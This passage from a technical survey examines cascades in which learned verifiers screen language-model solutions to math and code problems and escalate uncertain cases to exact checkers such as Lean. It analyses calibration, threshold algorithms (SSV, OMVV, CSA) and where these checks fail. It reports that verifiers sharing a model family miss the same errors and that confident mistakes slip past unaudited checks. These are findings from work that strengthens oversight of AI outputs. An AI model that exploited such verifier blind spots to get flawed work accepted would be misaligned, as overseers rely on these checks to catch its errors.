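| Park and colleagues | 0.10–0.28 | 0.09–0.15 | 0.24–0.51 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | 0.17–0.44 | 0.03–0.24 | 0.56–0.77 | 0.09–0.42 |

Both studies found that the PRM overestimated the chance of success, and by more on harder problems. The size of the error is less certain because the studies' raw figures differ for the same PRM and generators. One cause is that the chance of success depends on which model continues the solution, and the PRM has no information about which model that is. A finished solution is already right or wrong, so these figures are only a rough guide to errors in scoring complete answers.

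Park and colleagues also used the scores to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem, up to 64. On MATH500, the raw scores were so high that the system stopped after about one sample on average, and the weakest generator solved 22.8% of the problems, compared with 47.6% when it always took 64 samples. Corrected scores raised this to 46.2% while using 64% of the maximum number of samples. On AIME, the system used 91% to 100% of the maximum with corrected scores, partly because the rule deliberately used a low estimate of the chance of success. The rule takes all 64 samples only when that estimate is about 0.07 or less, so a cascade that rejected cases with estimates below 0.1 would reject most of these hard problems without an exact check.

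Simple corrections such as temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning did not work well. They give every solution with the same raw score the same corrected score, but a score of 0.97 may be reliable on an easy problem and far too high on a hard one. Park and colleagues found that these methods usually failed on AIME after being fitted to easier problems, and *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) found them of limited use for PRMs built on a model that reads images.

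More elaborate corrections use the PRM's internal state as well as its score, which lets them treat easy and hard problems differently, but their results vary between studies. Park and colleagues' quantile regression brought the ECE on AIME down to 0.10 or less in their own test, but Ma and colleagues got 0.42 to 0.55 with their adaptation of it. Ma and colleagues' own correction did better overall, but it was sensitive to a change of problems and could not make up for a PRM that ranked solutions poorly. Their MATH500 results also include questions used to fit the correction, so their AIME results are a better guide to new problems.

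### Tests of code verifiers

There is less calibration research on code. *Functional Entropy* compared several scores that need no trained verifier. Scores based on functional agreement often had an ECE (the average gap between the score and the share correct) below 0.20, while some scores based on the probabilities of the program's own tokens had an ECE above 0.70 in several SQL tests. Such scores may still rank programs well, but a cascade would have to correct them before applying fixed cut-offs. Trained scores can be sharper, but *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) points out that they need new labelled programs for every new domain or model.

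Ficek and colleagues found that, on one benchmark, four code reward models ranked the best program first for 70% to 75% of problems but ranked the worst program last for only 39% to 46%. A cascade that rejected programs scoring below a cut-off would therefore risk rejecting some that were better than others it kept. The study did not measure calibration directly.

### Outputs from an unfamiliar generator

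A verifier that worked well on one generator's outputs may fail on another's. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models judge each other's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same trend. Wrong solutions from weak generators often contained contradictions, while those from strong generators carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument.

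The verifiers were less likely to recognize correct solutions to harder problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and on hard problems their own answers were often wrong. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections sampled from the hard group. The rate at which the verifiers caught wrong solutions showed no clear trend as problems became harder.

Stronger generators reduced code verifiers' accuracy less in *Aletheia*. Venkatkrishna and colleagues asked each verifier to pick the only correct program from a list of two to five. Their best verifier was right 88.0% of the time on programs by familiar generators and 83.7% on programs by stronger ones, but only 66.8% when the wrong programs were nearly correct. The drop with stronger generators may be smaller because a verifier can compare the programs in a list but has nothing to compare a single solution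 with. A cascade that accepts or rejects outputs one at a time is closer to the setting Zhou and colleagues tested.

### Errors that never reach the exact checker

The main weakness of escalating only uncertain cases is that confident errors never reach the exact checker. In the invented example of 1,000 solutions, the cascade accepts 300, rejects 300 and escalates 400. Even if the exact checker judges all 400 correctly, 45 wrong solutions remain accepted and 18 correct ones remain rejected, so a better prover or a larger test suite would not change either number.

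Raising the accept cut-off to 0.98 would help only if most of the 45 wrong solutions scored just above 0.9. If they scored 0.99, the cascade would keep accepting them while it escalated many correct solutions with slightly lower scores. The cascade's records won't reveal this problem, because they contain exact verdicts only for uncertain cases. The usual remedy is random audits, which also send a few confident cases to the exact checker.

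### Mistakes shared by generator and verifier

Confident errors are especially likely if the verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the generator. In the opening example, one solution misread a fraction and got 45 instead of 5. A judge that solves the problem itself and misreads the fraction the same way will also get 45, and the agreement will look like confirmation. Running the judge again won't help if it misreads the fraction every time. Models with similar training data or a common base model may well make the same mistakes.

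*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in 37 models on nine benchmarks. It measured *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all the generator's answers. Gain was lowest when models checked their own answers and highest when the verifier came from another model family. The more a generator's solutions resembled the verifier's own, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. This is a correlation, and shared mistakes may not be its only cause. Newer reasoning models often check their work while solving a problem (Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs), so a second check by the same model has fewer errors left to catch.

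*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same base architecture did so substantially more often. More accurate models also did so more often, which suggests that choosing a verifier from another company may help less as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and harder questions did not explain the trend.

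However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that choosing judges from different model families did not consistently make their errors more independent. Two judges with the same base model, differing only in their random training seed, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A second judge therefore catches fewer errors than it would if the judges' errors were independent. If two judges each err on 20% of cases, both err on 4% when their errors are independent, on about 8% at a correlation of 0.24, and on about 10% at 0.38.

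Even a different type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two commercial "decision models" on tasks labeled by human raters. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and cascades that combined the two types brought only small gains. Some of these shared errors may come from the labels, since the raters sometimes disagreed. Mathematics and code leave less room for such disagreement, so judges could share fewer errors there. A cascade's operator can measure shared errors by running the exact checker on outputs that both judges accepted.

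## Setting the thresholds and correcting them as cases arrive

The cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9 in the opening example are the best choice if the scores are calibrated and either kind of mistake is as bad as having to run ten exact checks. If mistakes are more or less serious than that, the best cut-offs are different. Even good cut-offs have to be adjusted when a new generator or a harder set of problems changes how likely a verdict with a given score is to be correct.

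### Cut-offs from prices

Kiyani and colleagues derive the cut-offs from three rates that an operator wants to keep low. Their policy minimizes

escalation rate + λ₁ × false acceptance rate + λ₂ × false rejection rate,

where the operator chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. To apply this to a single output, let α₀ be the share of outputs that are wrong and α₁ the share that are correct. In a batch of n outputs, one more escalation adds 1/n to the escalation rate, while one more wrong acceptance adds 1/(α₀n) to the false acceptance rate. A wrong acceptance therefore costs as much as λ₁/α₀ checks, and a wrong rejection as much as λ₂/α₁ checks. If the score W is calibrated, the expected costs are:

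| Action | Expected cost at score W |
|---|---|
| Run the exact check | 1 |
| Accept without a check | λ₁(1 − W)/α₀ |
| Reject without a check | λ₂W/α₁ |

The best policy takes the action with the lowest loss for each output. It rejects the output when W is below α₁/λ₂, accepts it when W is above 1 − α₀/λ₁, and runs the check when W is between these two cut-offs.

Suppose half the outputs are correct, λ₁ is 10 and λ₂ is 4. The penalty is then 20(1 − W) for accepting and 8W for rejecting, so the cascade rejects scores below 0.125, accepts scores above 0.95 and escalates the rest. The solution that scored 0.55 in the opening example would have a penalty of 9 if accepted and 4.4 if rejected, so it goes to the exact checker.

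Because the weights apply to rates, the cut-offs also depend on how good the generator is. If 90% of the outputs were correct, the same weights would make a wrong acceptance count as much as 100 checks, because each one would be a larger share of the few wrong outputs. The escalation band would then run from 0.225 to 0.99. An operator who knows the effect of a single mistake, such as the time it takes to repair a faulty program, can set the two penalties directly.

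### When a check is worth its price

There is no escalation band when α₀/λ₁ + α₁/λ₂ is greater than 1. Suppose a check has a loss of 1 and a mistake of either kind has a loss of 1.5. Even at a score of 0.5, where the learned verifier is no help, guessing has an expected loss of 0.75, which is less than the loss from a check. The best policy then has a single cut-off, here 0.5, and never uses the exact checker.

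The same penalties can justify using one exact checker but not another. In the timings given earlier, an ordinary Lean check took about 1 second and Comparator, the strictest checker, took about 96 seconds. If the penalty for a mistake is 60 seconds of computing, it equals the time of 57 ordinary checks, and the band runs from about 0.02 to 0.98. But that penalty is less than two thirds of the time of one Comparator check, so no output is worth sending to Comparator.

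A wrong rejection often does little harm. If the generator can easily produce another correct candidate, the loss is roughly the compute needed for another sample. When that is less than the compute needed for an exact check, rejecting always has a lower expected loss than checking, and the band disappears however large the penalty for wrong acceptances. The loss from a wrong rejection is much larger on a hard problem where only one candidate in a hundred is correct.

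The cascade runs the learned verifier on every case, which also takes time. If the learned verifier takes time v per case, the exact check takes c and the escalation rate is e, the cascade takes an average of v + ec per case, compared with c for checking everything exactly. It is faster only if c is greater than v/(1 − e). For the Lean-proof classifier in the earlier table, v is 0.20 seconds, so with an escalation rate of 35%, the cascade saves time only if the exact check takes more than 0.31 seconds. An ordinary Lean check takes 1.05 seconds, and the cascade would reduce the average time per proof to about 0.57 seconds. With Comparator, the average would fall from 96 to about 34 seconds. These figures are rough and assume that every check returns a verdict. If half the checks were inconclusive, each verdict would take twice as long.

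### How 2% becomes 5%

Suppose a cascade processes 1,000 candidates, of which 400 are correct. It has a false acceptance rate of 2% and a false rejection rate of 5%, and it escalates 350 candidates.

| | Accepted unchecked | Rejected unchecked | Escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 230 | 20 | 150 | 400 |
| Wrong | 12 | 388 | 200 | 600 |
| Total | 242 | 408 | 350 | 1,000 |

The 12 wrong acceptances are 2% of the 600 wrong candidates but 5% of the 242 the cascade accepted without a check. The 5% matters more to someone who receives one of those 242. If the exact checker judges all escalated candidates correctly, the cascade accepts 392 in total, and 3.1% of them are wrong.

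An operator who wants at most 2% of the unchecked acceptances to be wrong therefore needs a much lower false acceptance rate. Even if the cascade kept all 230 correct acceptances, it could accept only 4 wrong candidates, a rate of about 0.7%.

### Selective Strong Verification

Prices determine the right cut-offs only if the scores are calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues drop that assumption in an algorithm called Selective Strong Verification (SSV). The operator chooses a target false acceptance rate f and a target false rejection rate r, and the algorithm adjusts the cut-offs as exact verdicts arrive. For each output, it does the following:

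1. It compares the score with the two cut-offs. The output falls in the accept region, the reject region or the uncertain region between them.
2. In the uncertain region, it always runs the exact check. In the other two regions, it usually accepts or rejects the output without a check, but with a small probability, such as 0.1, it runs the check anyway. This is a random audit.
3. If it ran a check, it follows the verdict, even if the score pointed the other way.
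4. If the check found the output wrong, it moves the accept cut-off. The cut-off goes up by η(1 − f)/q if the score was above it and down by ηf/q otherwise. Here η is the step size, and q is the probability that an output in that region gets a check: 0.1 for an audit and 1 in the uncertain region.
5. If the check found the output correct, it moves the reject cut-off. The cut-off goes down by η(1 − r)/q if the score was below it and up by ηr/q otherwise.

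The algorithm never lets the cut-offs cross, and an output that gets no check leaves both unchanged.

These steps move the accept cut-off towards the point where a share f of the wrong outputs scores above it. If the actual share is s, the upward moves are proportional to s(1 − f) and the downward moves to (1 − s)f, so the two balance when s equals f. This balance depends on dividing by q, a correction called importance weighting. Only one in ten confident outputs gets an audit, so each audit has to count ten times. Without the correction, a cascade with a 5% target could settle where about a third of the wrong outputs score above the cut-off.

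The correction also makes individual steps large. Suppose the target is 5%, the step size is 0.05 and the accept cut-off is 0.90. One audit that finds a wrong output raises the cut-off by 0.475, to 1.375. No score can be above 1, so the cascade accepts nothing without a check until about 150 more wrong outputs have brought the cut-off back down to 1. A step size of 0.005 would raise it only to about 0.95, but the cut-off would take longer to recover from a bad starting value.

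In one experiment with small Sudoku puzzles and targets of 10%, the starting cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.10 were too cautious, so the algorithm narrowed the uncertain region by moving them to 0.80 and 0.24. With targets of 5%, both cut-offs rose, from 0.95 to 0.988 and from 0.05 to 0.147.

### Errors that only audits reveal

Without audits, the algorithm would get exact verdicts only for outputs in the uncertain region. Every wrong output found there would have scored below the accept cut-off, so every correction would lower that cut-off. Every correct output found there would likewise raise the reject cut-off. The cut-offs would move toward each other until the uncertain region closed and the checks stopped, however many mistakes the cascade was making.

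Audits are also the only way to detect the problem when the operator switches to a new generator whose wrong solutions score 0.99. With an audit probability of 0.1, about nine of those solutions get through on average before an audit catches one and the cut-off rises.

In the batch of 1,000, auditing 10% of the confident cases would add about 65 checks to the 350 escalations. The audits would catch only about 1 of the 12 wrong acceptances and 2 of the 20 wrong rejections, so their main use is to measure errors. To estimate the 5% error rate among unchecked acceptances to within 2 percentage points, an operator needs about 460 audited acceptances, which would take about 19 batches to collect. SSV allows different audit probabilities for the accept and reject regions, so an operator who worries more about wrong acceptances can audit acceptances more often.

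### The size of the guarantee

Kiyani and colleagues prove that SSV keeps both error rates close to their targets, whatever the order of the cases and however poor the learned verifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false acceptance rate after N wrong outputs is at most f plus a slack of

(1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(Nq)) + ln(4/δ)/(3Nq),

where q is now the lowest audit probability. The table gives the slack for an audit probability of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and δ = 0.05.

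| Wrong outputs so far | Slack | Upper limit with a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 8% |

The guarantee is therefore of little use for a short run. N also counts only the wrong outputs, which are rare when the generator is good. On the easiest problems Kiyani and colleagues tested, 92.2% of the outputs were correct, so 1,000 wrong ones would take almost 13,000 outputs. The theorem also covers only a single check of the error rate, made after a number of cases fixed in advance. If an operator checks every day, the chance of seeing the rate above the limit at least once may exceed 5%.

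However, the formula is pessimistic. If the audit probability were 1, the exact checker would see every output and the false acceptance rate would be zero, but the formula would still give a slack of 0.12 for 1,000 wrong outputs. In the experiments, targets of 5% produced final error rates between 4.3% and 5.4%. But the team used different step sizes and starting cut-offs for different tasks and targets, so an operator who has not tuned these settings may control the error rate less accurately.

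Both error rates are averages over all cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 wrong outputs are about algebra and 100 are about geometry. If the cascade accepts 9 of the algebra outputs and 41 of the geometry outputs, it meets a 5% target even though it accepts 41% of the wrong geometry. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which arises because SSV uses only the score, not the problem itself. Separate cut-offs for each topic would help, but each would have fewer cases to learn from. With 100 wrong outputs, the slack is greater than 1, so the guarantee allows any error rate.

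### Savings on puzzles and competition problems

In the Sudoku experiment described earlier, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, filled in 4×4 grids and DeepSeek-Chat scored each digit. The table adds the results for three more error targets. Its last column, calculated from the published results, divides the increase in checks from the row above by the increase in the share of puzzles solved.

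| Target error rates | Puzzles solved | Exact checks per puzzle | Extra checks per extra puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exact checks | 33.6% | 0 | – |
| 20% | 36.2% | 0.76 | 29 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 | 17 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 | 26 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 | 81 |
| Every proposal checked | 44.2% | 5.32 | 223 |

Going from a 1% target to checking everything takes about 223 checks for each additional puzzle solved, compared with 17 to 29 in the upper rows. The figures in the last two rows are rough because they are based on differences of about one percentage point. A stricter target of 0.1% required 3.31 checks per puzzle and solved no more puzzles than the 1% target.

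The savings were smaller on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. SSV solved 60% of the problems with 2 exact checks per problem, while checking every candidate solved 63.5% with 2.8. That is only about 23 extra checks for each additional problem solved, so the case for checking every candidate is stronger at this level. The scores separated correct from wrong solutions less well on these problems. Correct solutions scored 0.64 on average and wrong ones 0.26, compared with 0.90 and 0.33 on an easier level.

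In the Sudoku experiment, the checker compared each digit with the known solution. In the MATH experiment, GPT-4o compared the final answer with a reference answer. Neither experiment used a proof assistant or a test suite. A new problem has no reference answer, and GPT-4o can make mistakes, so the results show how well SSV chooses which cases to check but give little evidence about the resources that real exact checks require.

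### Choosing among several learned verifiers

SSV relies on one learned verifier, which may work well on some problems and badly on others. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends SSV to several verifiers. Its algorithm, Online Multi-Verifier Verification (OMVV), gives each verifier a weight and picks one at random for each output, favoring those with higher weights. It lowers every verifier's weight, with larger reductions for more expensive verifiers. When an exact verdict arrives, it also lowers the weight of the verifier that ran, with a larger reduction the further its score was from the verdict. Over time, OMVV uses cheap and accurate verifiers more often.

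Each verifier has its own pair of cut-offs, which OMVV updates in the same way as SSV. OMVV applies them to the output of a regression rather than to the verifier's raw score. The regression combines that score with the share of the generator's other answers to the same problem that agree with the one being checked, and OMVV refits it as exact verdicts arrive. When an audit finds a wrong output, SSV stops the cascade from accepting it, while OMVV lets the acceptance stand and uses the audit only to inform later updates. OMVV's approach would suit a system that has to deliver outputs before the audit finishes, but it leaves known errors in place.

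Hajihashemi and Shen tested OMVV with two small verifiers, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, and set their costs at 0.10 and 0.20 times the cost of an exact check. They compared it with SSV using either verifier alone. All versions had a 20% target for each of the two error rates. For SSV, the table shows the better of the two verifiers' results on accuracy and on cost separately.

| Task | False acceptance, SSV (1.5B; 3B) | False acceptance, OMVV | Accuracy, SSV; OMVV | Cost per output, SSV; OMVV |
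|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77%; 58% | 16% | 69.8%; 73.3% | 0.34; 0.31 |
| Logic puzzles | 56%; 84% | 18% | 75.0%; 85.5% | 0.37; 0.37 |
| Trivia questions | 40%; 33% | 20% | 80.5%; 83.3% | 0.29; 0.28 |
| Algebra | 48%; 26% | 14% | 93.8%; 96.7% | 0.27; 0.26 |

SSV missed its false acceptance target on every task, whereas Kiyani and colleagues reported accurate control. The streams were short, and the guarantee is weak at that length. The 400 MATH problems, with five candidates each, gave at most 2,000 outputs. The verifiers were also poor, giving wrong MATH answers an average raw score of about 0.83. SSV with the larger verifier had a false acceptance rate of 58% on the MATH problems in their original order and 20% in a different order, so its control over short streams seems to depend heavily on the order of the cases.

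Most of OMVV's gain in accuracy over the SSV versions probably comes from the agreement signal and the refitted scores, which those versions lacked. Choosing between verifiers may contribute little. On MATH, the probability of using the cheaper verifier did fall from 0.55 on easy problems to 0.19 on hard ones. But the weights depend on past cases, not on the current problem, so OMVV cannot adapt its choice when the difficulty changes with every problem. In a test with that arrangement, it still solved 72.5% of the problems, about the same as when the difficulty changed every 25, 50 or 100 problems.

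The theory has a similar gap. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the average loss from choosing the wrong verifier, compared with using the best single verifier in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. This comparison is with a fixed choice, but the reason for having several verifiers was that the best choice changes over time.

The cost figures depend on an assumed price. A short program did the exact checks for the logic and algebra tasks, but the study priced each check the same as a call to GPT-4o. By the formula v/(1 − e), OMVV would save money on the algebra task only if an exact check cost more than 0.13 of that price, barely above the cheaper verifier's 0.10. A program that compares an answer with the known solution probably costs far less, so checking every output exactly would have been cheaper.

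### Limiting the errors among released outputs

SSV and OMVV control what share of the wrong outputs the cascade accepts. An operator may instead have promised that at most, say, 5% of the outputs it releases will be wrong. *Conformal Selective Acting* (CSA; Khosravi and Huo, 2026) controls that share directly. It releases outputs whose scores pass a cut-off and withholds the rest, using the exact checker's verdicts only to find out which cut-offs are safe.

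CSA does this by a form of betting. For each of 15 candidate cut-offs, it keeps a running total that starts at 1. Suppose the limit on errors is 10% and CSA bets 0.5 each time. Every correct output that passes the cut-off multiplies the total by 1.05, and every wrong one multiplies it by 0.55. If 10% or more of the outputs that pass are wrong, the total does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 150 is at most 1 in 150. CSA certifies a cut-off when its total reaches 150, so the chance of certifying any unsafe one of the 15 is at most 10%. It then uses the most lenient certified cut-off. In this example, certification takes 103 correct outputs if none are wrong, and each wrong output adds about 12 to the number of correct ones needed.

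This guarantee covers every moment of the run, unlike the one for SSV. Both allow some slack, which shrinks as the system releases more outputs. But this one needs stronger assumptions: higher scores have to mean fewer errors, and a cut-off that is safe now has to stay roughly safe. If that is in doubt, CSA can discard its certificates at regular intervals and start again, which uses up about 100 to 400 cases each time.

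In 480 simulated runs on eight sets of questions, CSA never exceeded its limit. This is less evidence than it seems, because each run repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order. CSA also stayed within its limit on 16 deliberately difficult orderings, but it released nothing on nine of them.

Like SSV, CSA controls only an average. In a test on MATH with a 40% limit on the error rate, it released 88% of the answers at the easiest level, and 11% of those were wrong. At the hardest level, it released 6% of the answers, and 49% of those were wrong. The overall error rate stayed within the limit because most of the released answers were to easier problems.

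The basic version of CSA runs the exact check on every output, so it saves no checks. A second version checks a random share of outputs and uses importance weighting to make up for the missing verdicts. Khosravi and Huo tested it on MATH problems with a limit of 40%, using 20 runs of 2,000 cases for each setting.

| Share checked | Cases before the first certificate | Delay compared with full checking | Outputs released | Released outputs that were wrong | Runs that exceeded the limit |
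|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 1.0× | 92.8% | 30.7% | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 138 | 2.0× | 86.1% | 29.1% | 3 of 20 |
| 20% | 312 | 4.5× | 70.6% | 24.7% | 6 of 20 |
| 10% | 705 | 10.1× | 46.7% | 17.8% | 6 of 20 |

Checking a tenth of the outputs delayed the first certificate about tenfold, as the theory predicts. CSA releases nothing before that point, so at the lowest checking rate it withheld the first third of the stream. In a stream of 100,000 cases, the same delay would hardly matter. The share of wrong outputs also fell, probably because only the stricter cut-offs received certificates in the time available.

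The average error rate stayed below 40% in every setting, but more runs exceeded the limit at some point when CSA checked fewer outputs (last column). With only 20 runs per setting, the difference between one and six such runs could be chance. Still, an operator with a strict limit should not assume that sparse checking is as safe in practice as full checking.

An operator could also save money by checking only the outputs that CSA releases. The guarantee would still hold, but CSA would have no data on the outputs it withholds and could never certify a more lenient cut-off. For the same reason, SSV audits some of the outputs it rejects.

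## Sending mathematical steps to a proof assistant

The threshold methods in the previous section assume that the exact checker returns a verdict whenever the cascade calls it. But before Lean can check a mathematical step written in English, language models have to translate the step, compare the translation with the original and search for a proof. A mistake at any of these stages can change the verdict.

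### One step through the procedure

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, give a simple example. A shirt is on sale for $14.40, which is 60% off, and a solution concludes that the original price was $36. Lean cannot see the rest of the solution, so the statement has to include the facts the step relies on. With shorter variable names, it reads:

`theorem test (sale orig : ℝ) (h₀ : sale = 14.40) (h₁ : sale = 0.4 * orig) : orig = 36`

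The step then goes through five stages:

1. Translation. A model writes the Lean statement from the step and its context. If it leaves out `h₁`, nothing connects the two prices, and the statement is false even though the step is right. Each attempt takes one model call.
2. Compilation. Lean checks that the statement is well formed, which usually takes about a second. This catches misspelled names and mismatched types but not a wrong or missing fact. A failure costs another translation.
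3. Comparison of meaning. A model translates the Lean statement back into English and judges whether the two versions agree. If the translator had written 0.6 instead of 0.4, the judge should notice that the sale price has become 60% of the original price. If it doesn't, the original price in the Lean version is $24, and the cascade will refute a correct step. If the judge wrongly objects to a good translation, the cascade pays for another one.
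4. Proof search. A prover tries to prove the statement and, separately, its negation. To refute this step, it would need two prices that satisfy both hypotheses with an original price other than $36. Every failed attempt costs another run of the prover.
5. Kernel check. Lean accepts or rejects each proof the prover writes. If a valid proof exceeds the time limit, the cascade loses a verdict it could have had.

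An easy, true step may need only one translation and one proof attempt. A step that Lean cannot decide uses up every attempt, so inconclusive verdicts tend to take the most compute. For example, *JURY-RL* (2026) allows as many as 8 translations and 16 proof attempts.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) had the reasoning model write its own Lean proofs for logic puzzles, without a separate translator. Only 13.77% of the proofs passed on one set of puzzles and 4.35% on another. Those that compiled often consisted of a single automatic command that had little to do with the model's reasoning. Such a proof does not check the steps that led to the conclusion, though it may confirm the conclusion itself.

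### When Lean rejects a sound step

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman et al., 2026) examined how often a step that fails in Lean is mathematically sound. Claude models wrote each step of a proof in both English and Lean, without feedback from Lean. A second model sorted the first failure in each proof by its apparent cause, and Claude Opus 5 judged a sample of 30 failed steps for each cause without seeing those labels.

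When the second model had attributed the failure to an error in the Lean code, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction, Opus 5 judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound. For the two most common mathematical causes, it still judged 43% of the steps sound. These rates are approximate because no person checked Opus 5's judgments, and a cascade that retries its translations and proofs should do better. But they confirm that a failed proof is weak evidence against a step. The team used the filtered verdicts to train a verifier that predicts them from the English text alone.

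*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whole answers instead of steps. When a proof fails, a model called the "error judge" reads it and decides whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault. If the judge attributes the failure to the mathematics, the reasoning model solves the problem again with Lean's feedback. If it attributes the failure to the code, the prover repairs the proof and leaves the answer unchanged. The system correctly answered all 93 problems in three competition sets, but it could retry after failures, while the models it was compared with had one attempt.

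Magenta also has a judge that compares each Lean statement with the original question before the proof search begins. Because this judge is a language model, Leang and colleagues call the final result a "soft certificate".

### HERMES: checking during the solution

HERMES, an agent built by Ospanov and colleagues, gives the reasoning model a tool for checking one step at a time. The tool's description includes instructions to verify every critical step and to use the tool when a step might contain a hallucination. Changing the description can change how often the model calls the tool. DeepSeek-V3.2 used it 5.5 times per problem on MATH-500 and 10.4 times on AIME 2025.

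For each step, HERMES makes up to four translations and stops when one compiles and its back-translation matches the original. It then makes up to four attempts to prove the statement and four to prove its negation, with a 60-second limit on Lean. Each problem has a total limit of 15 minutes, so ten checks on an AIME problem leave less than 90 seconds per check on average, because the reasoning also takes time.

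The tool returns one of three results:

- Proved. HERMES stores the step, and the model continues.
- Refuted. The model has to revise the step or try another approach.
- Failed. No translation passed, or the prover found neither a proof nor a refutation. The model may continue, but it should check the step itself.

HERMES adds the three most relevant stored steps to the context of each new translation as hypotheses, so later proofs don't have to repeat earlier work. But if Lean proves a mistranslation of a wrong step, that step can enter the store, and later proofs would then rest on a false hypothesis.

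The prover found a proof for 87% of the translated steps on MATH-500 and 76% on AIME. Ospanov and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining steps it refuted and how many it left undecided. The percentages exclude steps that never got an acceptable translation. Human experts judged 86% of the audited translations faithful on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME, so some proofs probably established something other than the intended step.

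Coverage also depends on the topic. In samples of 50 undecided steps from each benchmark, 16 on MATH-500 and 14 on AIME were about geometry. Lean's mathematical library has about 5,800 declarations (definitions and theorems) for geometry, compared with more than 56,000 for algebra. An operator whose problems are mostly geometric will probably see more failed checks than average.

### Accuracy and compute compared with PRMs

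The PRM baselines had each model write five solutions and returned the one with the best score, while HERMES wrote only one. Each cell in the table gives three accuracies, in percent, for a single unchecked solution, the better of two PRMs, and HERMES.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.8; 87.8; 91.2 | 95.8; 96.4; 97.2 | 95.8; 97.2; 98.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0; 23.3; 30.0 | 63.3; 80.0; 86.7 | 50.0; 60.0; 70.0 |
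| CollegeMath | 69.1; 70.2; 73.0 | 75.2; 75.9; 78.9 | 79.8; 80.4; 83.3 |
| HARDMath2 | 4.3; 5.7; 6.6 | 23.2; 28.4; 31.3 | 25.6; 27.8; 33.6 |

HERMES did better than both PRMs in all twelve comparisons, by 0.8 to 10 percentage points. The advertised gain of "up to 40%" is the relative increase from 50% to 70% on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so a ten-point difference is three problems. However, the advantage held when the team repeated the test five times. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 74.7% with HERMES and 57.3% with the better PRM. Outcome reward models came closer to HERMES, and with Qwen3-8B on AIME, two of them did better, averaging 30.7% compared with 28.0% for HERMES.

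Across the four benchmarks, HERMES used between a sixth and a quarter as many reasoning tokens as the methods that scored five solutions. Ospanov and colleagues estimate that it needed about 80% less computation on the harder benchmarks, even including the translation and proof models. But HERMES writes one solution instead of five, which alone would reduce the writing by 80%, so the estimate doesn't show that checking a solution with Lean takes less computation than scoring it with a PRM. The estimate also excludes the processor time Lean uses.

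Sampling enough solutions and choosing among them with a reward model can beat HERMES. With 20 or more Qwen3-8B solutions per problem, one reward model passed 92%, but it used about 28 times as many tokens. The two approaches also work together. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 80.0% on AIME when HERMES produced five solutions and an outcome reward model chose among them.

### A weak checker can do harm

The number of translation attempts mattered more than the number of proof attempts. On HARDMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems, Ospanov and colleagues varied both for DeepSeek-V3.1:

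| Translation attempts | 1 proof attempt | 4 proof attempts | 16 proof attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.6% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 23.7% | 30.3% | 31.8% |
| 8 | 23.2% | 30.8% | 33.7% |

With one translation attempt, accuracy was only 16.6% even with 16 proof attempts. The same model solved 22.7% of the problems without any checks, according to the paper's counts by topic, so checking with only one translation attempt lowered its accuracy. Failed checks probably used up the limited token budget or led the model to abandon sound reasoning.

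Replacing the prover model with Lean's built-in solvers similarly lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 97.4% to 93.0%, below the 95.6% average without checks. On AIME, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 50.0%, close to the unchecked average of 48.0%. An operator should therefore compare accuracy with and without any such checker before using it.

### Safe: checking after the solution

Safe starts checking after the model has written five complete solutions. A language model splits each solution into steps, and GPT-4o translates the steps into formal statements, with up to three attempts per step. A prover then tries up to 16 times to prove each statement. Safe never tries to prove a statement's negation, so it cannot refute a step. It gives each step one of four labels: needs no check, could not be translated, proved, or not proved.

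The labels are noisy. Of 43,652 steps, 71% had a translation that compiled, and the prover proved 81% of those. Liu and colleagues found that 56.7% of the proved steps came from solutions with a correct final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps the prover failed to prove. A sound step can appear in a wrong solution, so these are not error rates for Lean. But rejecting every solution with an unproved step would discard many correct ones.

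Safe therefore passes the sequence of labels to a small neural network, trained on past solutions to estimate how likely each pattern is to end in a correct answer. It combines the network's score with a PRM's score and returns the solution with the highest combined score. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500. The middle columns show the accuracy of Lean's labels alone and of the PRM combined with an outcome reward model instead of Lean.

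| Model that wrote the solutions | PRM alone | Lean labels alone | PRM and ORM | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
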